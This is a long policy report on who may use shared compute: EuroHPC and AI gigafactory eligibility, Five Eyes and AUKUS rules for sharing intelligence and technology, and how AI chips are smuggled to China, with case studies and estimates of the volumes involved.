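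Partial members have no vote on EuroHPC's board. They can apply to join if they are willing to contribute money and can show how their national computing strategy fits with EuroHPC's. Japanese organisations have been able to take part in Pillar II provisionally since January 2026, but the regulation reserves machine time for associated countries, so they probably have to wait for it until Japan's agreement takes effect.

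### Ownership, security and commercial use

Within each layer, narrower rules exclude some applicants. They apply differently to users, grant recipients and suppliers.

Under the regulation, users need only reside, or be established or located, in an eligible country to qualify for machine time. A Chinese citizen who works at a Munich university qualifies. A Chinese company's German subsidiary also appears to qualify, although EuroHPC's board can set further conditions. American law partly fills this gap. If a supercomputing centre gave Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP, its suppliers would need a licence under the November 2026 rule to ship it more advanced chips.

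Grants can come with a stricter test. A Horizon Europe call may exclude or restrict an organisation in an eligible country if someone in an ineligible country controls it. The EU can also limit a call to its own members, or to members and named partners, to protect its "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". Organisations under EU sanctions cannot take part, even as unpaid partners or subcontractors.

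EuroHPC can restrict suppliers for security reasons too, and it gives credit to bids that add value within the EU. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, sued through its Belgian subsidiary over a EuroHPC purchase and lost in October 2022. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) treats the judgment as support for a "European approach" to buying supercomputers.

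Commercial users pay market prices and can receive at most 20% of the EU's share, which is 10% of a high-end machine or 7% of a mid-range one, though small and medium-sized companies can get free time for their own innovation projects. EuroHPC plans to serve larger industrial users with separate hardware, and its board approved a call for tenders for an industrial-grade supercomputer on 17 November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

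The limit on military use has loosened. Under the 2021 text, use of the machines had to "focus on civilian applications", although the EU could already demand direct access for its security and defence. The Council left the civilian phrase out of the version in force since January 2026.

### Who may own, supply and use an AI gigafactory

The January 2026 amendment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), also created a legal basis for AI gigafactories. Each would have more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with about 25,000 in the largest AI factory, and cost an estimated €3–5 billion, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), a note to ministers. The EU's total budget for EuroHPC from its main programmes is about €4.1 billion, so most of the money must come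 from elsewhere.

The EU will pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or buy machine time in advance to the same value. States must at least match that, and a private consortium covers the rest. If the EU pays the full 17% and states pay exactly the same, the split for a site with 100,000 chips is:

- EU: the equivalent of 17,000 chips
- contributing states: the equivalent of 17,000 chips
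- private consortium: the equivalent of 66,000 chips

The company that leads the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there. An American cloud company's Irish subsidiary would fail this test, as would a British company. The test is harder to avoid than the American headquarters test, because moving the head office does not change who controls the company. Other members may come from participating states, so a British company could join without leading. The call for tenders can also admit companies from associated and other countries if they do not threaten the EU's security and defence interests. A country can make it easier for its companies to take part by signing a cooperation agreement on gigafactories. The *CfT AIGF Tender Specifications V1* (2026) set out the eligibility criteria for bidders and the rules on entities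 under EU sanctions.

Companies that sell equipment to a gigafactory must meet the same security conditions as consortium members. In practice, EuroHPC cannot use these conditions to exclude American chip designers, because no European company could supply 100,000 comparable chips. EuroHPC may negotiate bulk contracts for processors that all the consortia can use.

The EU's share of computing time on the gigafactories is open on much the same terms as the supercomputers, so British, Swiss and probably Canadian teams will qualify. But non-EU participating states can vote only on the supercomputers' access rules, not on the gigafactories', which are left to EU members and the Commission.

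The private portion could be two-thirds of the site. Users from outside the EU have to meet the same eligibility conditions as foreign members of the consortium. Each gigafactory will also have a public body made up of the Commission and the states that helped to pay for it. This body must approve in advance any access deal with a foreign organisation that "might raise concerns" about EU interests or security. It must also approve a change of ownership or the removal of important equipment from the EU.

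This is the closest EuroHPC comes to the American vetting of data centres. Its obvious weakness is that the operator has to recognise a worrying customer before asking for approval. The amendment contains no size threshold comparable to the 12 million TPP in the American rule, and no duty to trace a customer's ultimate parent. The Commission can, and probably should, add both to the contract that each operator signs.

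### A boundary around a public resource

EuroHPC exists to share out machines that taxpayers have bought. Its designers mainly wanted to treat countries fairly, support good science and avoid unfair subsidies to business, and its checks serve those aims well. Experts review large proposals. Host centres submit a yearly audit of who used the time, and the board monitors how much goes to each country and type of user.

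Checks on small AI projects are light. For the smallest allocations, EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access AI Factories* describes an eligibility check and a technical assessment that together take at most two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers start-ups and other small companies up to 50,000 hours of chip time over three months, with approval in four working days. That is about 23 chips running continuously, and a 100,000-chip cluster could do the same work in half an hour. A quick check seems reasonable at this scale, though a small allocation is still enough to adapt an existing model for a harmful purpose.

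The rules on results would make little sense in an export-control system. Users have to follow open-science rules and share what they learn, except for small companies working on their own innovations. The 2026 amendment goes further by allowing free computing time for European projects that build open frontier models, on condition that the developers make them widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. If developers publish such a model's weights online, a laboratory in Beijing can download them, even though it could never have applied for time on the machine.

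The EU also does not fully control the supply of machines. In its 2025 evaluation, the European Commission described Europe's "total dependency on US high end processors" and said Nvidia had 98% of the market for supercomputer accelerators, the chips that do most of the AI work. EuroHPC is paying for alternatives. Rhea, a European processor, is due to power one section of JUPITER, and the DARE project is developing AI chips based on RISC-V, an open standard that no single country can license or withhold. The Commission expects these projects to affect Europe's independence only in the medium to long term. Until then, European governments can choose who uses a supercomputer in Germany or Finland, but they can replace its chips only if the United States gives permission or at least does not object.

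## Sharing by clearance: Five Eyes and AUKUS

European governments decide mainly by country who may use their shared supercomputers. Intelligence agencies also start with the country, then check each person, building and computer that will handle a secret. The Five Eyes countries, all in the top tier for chips under the Diffusion Rule, have shared intelligence this way for decades. Since 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have applied a looser version of this system to military technology through AUKUS, the security partnership they formed in 2021.

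### An agreement to share by default

On 5 March 1946 Britain and the United States signed the agreement now known as UKUSA, which continued their wartime exchange of intercepted communications. The US National Security Agency's *UKUSA Agreement Release* traces the exchange to separate arrangements that the US Army and Navy made with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand during the war. Canada joined in 1948 and Australia in 1956, according to Statewatch's *National Archive publishes details of the 1946 UKUSA agreement for first time*.

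The agreement covers signals intelligence from collecting foreign messages to breaking codes and translating the results. The partners exchange everything they produce unless one asks to exclude something and the other agrees. For many destinations, chip export controls instead prohibit exports unless the government grants a license.

Both governments also promised not to tell any third party about the pact. GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. When the campaign group Privacy International sued for more documents, the latest public version dated from 1956. Its lawsuit produced appendices from 1959 to 1961, so outsiders still know the current rules mostly from marking guides, leaks and old texts.

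Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* also examines a 1961 security agreement between the two countries that gives a rare view of the "third party rule". Under this rule, a government may not pass on a partner's secret without the partner's consent. Privacy International considers the rule an obstacle to oversight, because an agency can cite it when a court or parliament asks to see a partner's material.

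### Markings, people and buildings

Officials put these limits on the document itself. The main markings are:

| Marking | Who may read the document |
|---|---|
| REL TO, followed by country codes | Cleared people from the listed countries ("FVEY" stands for all five) |
| NOFORN | No foreign nationals, including allies |
| ORCON | Recipients approved by the agency that wrote it, which must agree before anyone passes it on or reuses its contents |
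| AUSTEO | Australian citizens only |

A reader also needs a security clearance at the right level and a work reason to see the document, which officials call need-to-know. Each country vets its own people, checking things like their finances, criminal records and foreign contacts, and the partners generally accept the result. The reader must use an approved computer in an approved building, usually without a phone.

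### One report, from Maryland to Canberra

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages about a plan to move AI chips from Singapore to China. An analyst writes a report and classifies it by how much damage a leak could do. If the details of how the agency got the messages are too sensitive for allies, the analyst can write a full version marked NOFORN and a shorter one for the Five Eyes.

The shorter version reaches the Australian Signals Directorate over a secure network. An analyst there can open it with an Australian clearance, because the NSA relies on Australia's vetting. If the Australians want to warn Malaysian customs, they need the NSA's permission. The NSA can refuse, agree, or write a third version that reveals less. The Australians need permission even if they retype the report under their own letterhead, because the restriction covers the information as well as the file.

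These limits are harder to respect if the Australians train an AI model on the report. They would need an approved computer, and the model would have to carry the strictest marking of anything in its training data. If the NSA later withdrew its consent, the Australians could delete the report from a database, but engineers have no reliable way to remove one document's influence from a trained model without retraining it. A safer design keeps the reports in a database with their markings and lets the model search only those the user may read.

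### What AUKUS made licence-free

AUKUS has two parts. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced military technology, including AI. The United States loosened two sets of export rules in 2024 to make this work easier.

The first set covers civilian goods, dual-use goods and less sensitive military items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) removed licence requirements for many military, missile-related and satellite items going to Britain and Australia from 19 April. The bureau had been issuing more than 1,800 licences a year for these goods. It estimated that exporters would save about 882 hours of paperwork, or half an hour per application, though the wait for an answer was probably the bigger burden. Firearms and some related items still need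 a licence.

The second set, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers more sensitive weapons and military technology. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) created an exemption that took effect on 1 September. A company can transfer a military item or technical data without a licence if it meets these conditions:

- The transfer is to or within the territory of the three countries.
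- Everyone who sends, receives or brokers the item qualifies to use the exemption.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- The deal is too small to require notice to Congress, and does not involve making significant military equipment abroad.

American companies qualify by registering with the State Department, if they are still eligible for export licences. A British or Australian company has to become an "Authorized User" by signing a set of terms and passing vetting by both its own government and the American one. According to the Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), more than 700 had done so by December 2025, which is about 44 a month since the exemption began.

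The requirement covers anyone with access to the item, including some freight forwarders. If even one party does not qualify, the whole transaction loses the exemption. The State Department has not agreed to announce removals from the list of users, so exporters have to keep checking it.

Under a related exemption, British or Australian citizens who also hold another nationality can receive classified items if they have a clearance equivalent to the American "Secret" level or above. They must also be Authorized Users or work for a qualifying organisation.

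### What stays excluded

The Excluded Technology List includes much missile technology, cluster munitions, parts made only for the F-22 fighter, and design know-how for crewed submarines. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for Britain and Australia and found that the list would have kept about 18% of them out of the exemption. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the final rule of December 2025 did not shorten the list, but the State Department has promised to review it every year for the first five years.

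The United States also keeps control over technology after exporting it, in effect the same right that the third party rule gives it over intelligence. A British company that receives technical data under the exemption needs American authorisation to send Poland the data or a product made with it. One commenter asked the State Department to let the three countries approve transfers to NATO and Five Eyes partners themselves, but the department declined.

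The exemption does not cover Canada or New Zealand, although Canada has its own older exemptions. Congress wrote the law for Britain and Australia, on condition that their export controls were comparable to American ones. In March 2024, Australia passed laws to control re-exports of goods from Australia and disclosures of sensitive technology to some foreigners inside the country. The exemption is closer than the Diffusion Rule to Belfield's idea of access as a reward for better regulation, but other countries cannot earn it by passing similar laws.

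### Do the changes cover AI?

The changes made almost no difference to commercial AI chips. Ordinary British and Australian buyers did not need a licence for an H100 before April 2024 and still do not. BIS mentions AI in its 2024 rule only as one of Pillar II's fields. The restrictions on Chinese-owned buyers and on large rentals to Chinese companies still apply in both countries, even to an Authorized User.

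The Excluded Technology List does not name AI models. A general-purpose chatbot is not a military item, so its developer does not need the exemption. But the rules can control software developed for a weapon along with the weapon itself. The list would probably exclude a model that steers a missile but not one that schedules repairs for army trucks. In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced shared algorithms for processing sonar data from one another's patrol aircraft. A company that supplied such software might still need a licence, because the list excludes some advanced sonar.

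The rules on servers matter more for cloud computing. A server in any of the three AUKUS countries counts as permitted territory, but technical data may pass only between qualified parties. A separate rule lets companies store unclassified data on other servers if they encrypt it to a set standard. But a model usually has to work on decrypted data, so the cloud company's staff may be able to see it.

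### AUKUS work on AI in 2026

The best public example of model sharing is from April 2023, when the three AUKUS countries ran a joint trial in England with drones and ground vehicles that searched for military targets. The countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were flying.

It is less clear how much equipment has reached the armed forces since then. In *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published in December by the Australian think tank ASPI, Bryce Barros warns that Pillar II risks producing activity without consistently delivering equipment the military can use. Barros wants the partners to measure the time from an agreed military need to the first working equipment, instead of counting demonstrations.

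AI may not be the next priority either. Shephard's *Five years on* predicts that Pillar II will concentrate on shared payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare, although some of these will probably contain AI. In July 2026 Australia awarded only $6.2 million to three companies under a maritime innovation challenge, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). If those are Australian dollars, that would pay for roughly a hundred chips in a large AI cluster.

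Britain and the United States announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomy in September 2026. The partnership brings together the Pentagon's AI office and Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the head of the British armed forces, according to the UK Government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. They plan to work on protecting critical infrastructure and on systems that can operate together. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

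### What computing the allies share

The allies have connected some of their classified networks and are building clouds that should make it easier to exchange data. In July 2024 Australia announced that Amazon would build a Top Secret cloud for its intelligence agencies and military, at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. The data centres will be in Australia. American intelligence agencies have used classified commercial clouds for more than a decade.

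In September 2025, Britain announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud to help defence and intelligence staff share classified information with the United States. The UK Government's *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says critical data will stay under direct British control. The two countries can therefore share information without either gaining a right to use the other's processors.

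Britain and Australia both rely on American companies for these clouds, which gives Washington some of the leverage over insiders that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. Britain is trying to reduce its dependence. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that a March 2026 directive told government departments to prioritise British AI suppliers, and that a £500 million unit is investing in British AI companies.

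In April 2024 the five countries' cyber agencies jointly published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, voluntary guidance that recommends organisations keep model weights in isolated, tightly restricted storage. British and American officials have also worked together on testing, including a joint test of Kimi K3.

As of early December 2026, no public record shows that the Five Eyes or AUKUS countries share a pool of AI chips. A secret one could exist, given that GCHQ took 60 years to acknowledge the UKUSA agreement itself. But the published projects are all national clouds, networks for exchanging data, or joint research.

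Belfield's plan for an allied AI project in shared data centres remains a proposal. The nearest official wording is in the UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, a 2026 statement by Britain and Ukraine that lists "secure data and compute pathways" among areas for cooperation. Ukraine is outside both Five Eyes and AUKUS, and the declaration expresses an intention to cooperate but doesn't describe a working facility. Allies sharing computing power would have to agree whose work runs first in a crisis, which is probably harder than agreeing to share reports.

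### Cleared people who leaked

Personal vetting can exclude an untrustworthy person in an allied country, which a country list cannot do. But someone who passes vetting can still leak, and sharing increases the number of people who could.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a cleared NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files. A British official later told a court that devices seized from a journalist's partner held about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Britain had relied on the American system to vet Snowden. The leak also damaged Australia's relations with Indonesia, which recalled its ambassador after journalists reported from the files that Australia had targeted the Indonesian president's phone.

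Ten years later, police arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who had posted secret documents in an online chat group. Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance and worked in computer support. An Air Force investigation found that supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and had failed to report it properly. The initial vetting may have been too lenient, but his colleagues also had later chances to stop him.

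Any partner can be the source of a leak. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, sold material from a shared Five Eyes network to Russia and pleaded guilty in 2012.

These few cases, among more than a million people with high-level clearances, suggest that vetting works poorly without monitoring, not that it is useless. Snowden and Teixeira both had technical jobs, and people who maintain computers can often open files they have no need to read. AI data centres depend on the same kind of staff.

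Size gives model weights some protection that documents lack. Teixeira copied out text by hand and photographed pages, but nobody could do that with Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights. If a data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, copying them over the network would take about 32 days. Someone with physical access to the storage could still carry them out on a drive.

### When a member holds back

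Five Eyes countries share intelligence by default, but each can stop when its own law or policy requires it. In late 2013 Canada's signals-intelligence agency found that it had not properly hidden Canadians' identities in some communications data it gave to its partners. It suspended sharing of that data, and the public learned of the decision in January 2016. The United States went further in 1985, when it sharply reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand after New Zealand's government refused a visit by an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons.

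In both cases the alliance survived, partly because each member had its own agencies and kept the reports it had already received. A country that relied on an ally's data centre would be more exposed. If the host cut off access, the country would immediately lose its computing and any training run it had not saved elsewhere.

### What commercial data centres could adopt

Governments could apply several of these practices to commercial data centres:

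- **Approved buildings.** The 2024 validated-end-user programme already asked for much of this, but officials could require stronger checks where a company stores the weights of its most advanced models.
- **Vetted administrators.** A data centre has far fewer administrators than customers. Operators could also require two people to approve any large transfer of weights.
- **Approval by two governments.** A Malaysian operator could apply through its own government and then pass an American check, much as a British company does under AUKUS. Malaysia would have a formal role and more information about what its data centres are doing.
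- **Consent before onward transfer.** A developer that lends its weights to an approved operator could forbid the operator to pass them on, and keep a list of who holds copies.

Vetting cloud customers would be much harder. The AUKUS process approved about 44 companies a month, while a large cloud provider has many thousands of customers and signs up new ones every day. Governments could realistically vet the few customers that want enough chips to train a frontier model, but not everyone who rents a server.

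The need-to-know principle also suits general-purpose computing poorly. An intelligence officer can judge whether a colleague needs a particular report, but a cloud operator often cannot see what a customer is running, and many customers would object if it could. When a customer buys an hour of chip time, there are no contents to mark as secret. An operator also could not easily copy the rules on nationality, because AI companies employ and serve people from all over the world and, like Anthropic in June 2026, may not know their users' nationalities.

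Clearances would be most practical for staff in a separate section of an ordinary data centre, reserved for advanced model weights and sensitive government work. Amazon and Google already know how to run such facilities. These sections would cost more, and security agencies can take months to vet the staff, so companies would have little reason to use them for ordinary customers.

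## How chips leave the circle: re-export and smuggling

Officials apply all of these tests before the chips arrive, so a buyer who passes can still sell them to someone who would have failed. Smugglers have moved American AI chips into China, probably several hundred thousand by the end of 2025, by buying them where the sale was lawful and then shipping them on.

### From the designer to the data centre

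Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. Companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Asus build them into servers, often with eight chips in each. The largest cloud companies buy from these firms directly. A smaller buyer may go through a distributor and then a local reseller, and can later sell the servers second-hand.

Suppose that in early 2026 a server maker in California sold 1,000 H100s to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor sold them to a reseller in Malaysia, which sold them to a broker, who flew them to Shenzhen. The sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no American licence, so the server maker and the distributor broke US rules only if they knew where the chips were going. Knowledge is defined as broadly here as in the rule on rented chips, and includes deliberate ignorance. A seller that notices a warning sign, or "red flag", has to look into it before shipping.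 One example is a customer that orders more servers than its building could power. But a seller that asks sensible questions and gets plausible answers has generally done its duty, even if the answers were lies.

The broker needs a licence to send the chips to China, regardless of what the broker knew. BIS can fine an exporter for an unlicensed shipment without proving intent, but a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully. The broker is the hardest person in the chain to punish, because a small trader in South-East Asia may have no American assets and can open a new company under another name. Nvidia has the most to lose and the most money to spend on checks, but it is furthest from the last sale.

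BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that every extra intermediary makes diversion easier. C4ADS, a non-profit that researches illicit trade, wants stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) also recommends that chip producers verify that their products reach only authorised buyers. That would put more of the burden on the companies best able to carry it. Nvidia can't inspect a reseller's books, but it could refuse to supply distributors that won't name their customers.

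### Why checking the first destination fails

Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misrepresenting who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that the Singaporean government did not know their final destination. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the allegations against one of the men, Li Ming, involve about 5,600 H100s worth $140 million. Lawyers for another defendant, surnamed Wei, told Singapore Law Watch that he and his companies would contest all the charges.

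An American official who checked only the shipment to Singapore would have seen a lawful sale. The onward shipment to Malaysia would also have looked lawful, because the US did not require a licence to export the chips to either country at the time.

The invoice addresses in sales records also give almost no indication of where chips are. According to Fortune (2025), a senior Singaporean official said in early 2025 that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but that chips delivered there accounted for less than 1% of its revenue. The gap alone is not evidence of smuggling, since multinational companies often pay through a Singapore office for equipment they install elsewhere.

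In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring exporters of high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give 30 days' notice before shipment, Fortune (2025) reported. A permit rule mostly affects exporters who declare what they are shipping. More than a year later, Malaysia's trade minister was still asking Washington for the names of the companies importing the chips.

In November 2026 the United States imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. This is a better answer, because BIS can ask about the end user before the first delivery. But a reseller can still take delivery without a licence in Japan, Taiwan or the United States. BISI notes that Chinese companies in America can buy the same chips there, since a domestic sale is not an export. The Texas company Hao Global sent about 1,776 H100s to China, according to a plea deal that Epoch AI cites.

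### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) records that a grand jury in New York had indicted them two days earlier. The Washington Times (2026) names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, an American, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, both Taiwanese. Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board.

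The indictment describes this route:

1. Super Micro assembled servers with Nvidia chips in the United States.
2. The defendants arranged sales worth $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors do not name.
3. The servers went through Taiwan to that company, and someone there repackaged them, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.
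4. Brokers who worked with the defendants sent most of them on to China.

Of the $2.5 billion worth of servers, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. For the rest, they rely partly on the argument that the South-East Asian company had nowhere to store or use so many machines. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips with the computing power of 141,000 H100s, but it assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China.

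A buyer with no room for the equipment it orders is an obvious red flag. But if the allegations are true, the people who should have been suspicious were running the scheme, and rules that rely on the seller's suspicion don't work in that case.

Liaw left the board and pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors unsealed the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant.

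### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is harder to judge because officials have published much less evidence. It was once a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. The New York Times found that it had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors, which it allegedly made available to Chinese companies or re-exported to China. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises those findings and Nvidia's denial that Megaspeed had ties to China.

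Of the two alleged activities, renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful until November 2026, but sending the chips to China without a licence was not. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, sellers also needed a licence for every advanced chip they supplied to it.

Bloomberg later reported larger figures, which Epoch AI quotes. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's own inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

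Megaspeed's funding is also suspicious. Thairath Online reports that the company imported equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand and did not explain how it paid, and that the company denies all the allegations.

The Commerce and Justice Departments published their own account on 17 November 2026, in a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026):

- **2024:** Commerce opens an investigation after it notices suspicious activity.
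- **May 2025:** Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials visit the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang.
- **Afterwards:** Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation.

Eight days before the joint statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that gave a less flattering account. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not mention Nvidia's lawyer. Both accounts could be partly right if Commerce stopped its own work when Justice took over. The joint statement announced no charges and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*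 (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that police in Singapore found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning. Singapore's investigations are continuing.

### Seven companies on the Entity List

BIS does not need a conviction to cut off a company. On 23 November 2026 it filed a rule that added Megaspeed's Singapore company and six others to the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which places them in three countries:

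- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International Pte., Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata
- **Malaysia:** PT Megaspeed International, MSFusion and Speedmatrix
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

Anyone who wants to supply these companies with an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default. BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not find that any of them had diverted a chip.

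Apex's parent, the Chinese technology company Alibaba, called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and promised to pursue all legal avenues (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Sellers already needed a licence to supply Apex with advanced chips because its parent is Chinese, but the listing extends the requirement to ordinary American software and spare parts.

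A low standard of proof lets BIS act before more chips disappear, but it acted against Megaspeed only 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Nvidia's own list did not bind other suppliers during that time. The Entity List does, but it cannot recover chips that Megaspeed has already bought.

### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly denied in 2025 that China was obtaining the most advanced American chips. CyberScoop quotes him as saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

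Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

His two claims are compatible because, under the knowledge standard, Nvidia can obey the law even if its chips end up in China, provided it neither knew nor avoided finding out. Senators therefore have good reason to ask what the company knew about Megaspeed before June 2025. They also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who is no longer at Megaspeed. The relationship gives investigators another reason to examine how carefully Nvidia checked this customer, though it does not prove that the company knew of any diversion.

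Senators in the continuing inquiry raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

### How many chips?

Researchers have published three main estimates of how many banned chips reach China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the earliest for the Center for a New American Security. They multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used that figure to project sales for 2025. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026.

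The table converts them into H100-equivalents, since a newer chip can do the work of two or more H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

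Epoch AI worked from both ends of the chain. At the export end, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then had to guess how much smuggling stays hidden, and that guess matters enormously. If all the allegations were true, the total would be:

- about 350,000 if investigators and reporters had detected 80% of it
- about 1.1 million if they had detected 25%, which is Epoch AI's central assumption
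- about 2.8 million if they had detected 10%

Its central estimate by this method is lower, at 530,000, because it also allows for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China.

Epoch AI adapted Grunewald and Fist's method to estimate smuggling from the Chinese end. It assumed that between 38 and 150 vendors operated in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave an estimate of 700,000 through 2025. The combined estimate is the average of the two simulations.

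The similar totals are less reassuring than they look because all three estimates depend on the same vendor model. Some of the same news reports also provide evidence for both halves of Epoch AI's estimate. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of the alleged chips at the export end. If Megaspeed can account for its missing 50,000 chips, the alleged total falls by about two-fifths. Scaling up from known cases is also somewhat doubtful, because large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones.

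Epoch AI estimates that China obtained roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents of compute through legal imports and its own production, about four times the 282,000 in the allegations. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about 20% of China's total at the low end of the range, a third at the central estimate and 57% at the high end. An earlier estimate by Grunewald, in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*, was similar, at between a tenth and a half of the country's capacity for training AI models in a single year.

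None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or own through foreign subsidiaries.

### Do the leaks mean the controls have failed?

Export controls that let through a third of China's compute look like a failure. According to Epoch AI's figures, smuggling also tripled between 2024 and 2025, and about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which the United States still refuses to sell to China. Selling smuggled chips inside China is legal, so vendors can advertise openly. In 2024, a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock banned chips.

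Penalties have not kept pace with smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged 17 people in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration, according to the joint statement. Fortune (2026) reported in May that BIS had announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for illegal shipments of semiconductor technology to China. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials alone, which had shipped chipmaking machines. The rest equals about 7% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

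Even so, smugglers have not come close to replacing normal trade. In April 2025, the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia had sold almost $18 billion worth there since launching it in 2024, or more than $3 billion a quarter. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought in over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the three months after the ban. Reporters will have missed some, but smuggled chips probably made up for less than half of the lost sales.

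The longer-term picture is similar. China provided about 22% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls of October 2022. If it had acquired the same share of the world's AI compute, it would have had nearly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's figures. It actually had about two million, including smuggled chips. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's revenue also came from gaming chips and China's share might have fallen anyway as American companies spent more. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the controls had a real effect.

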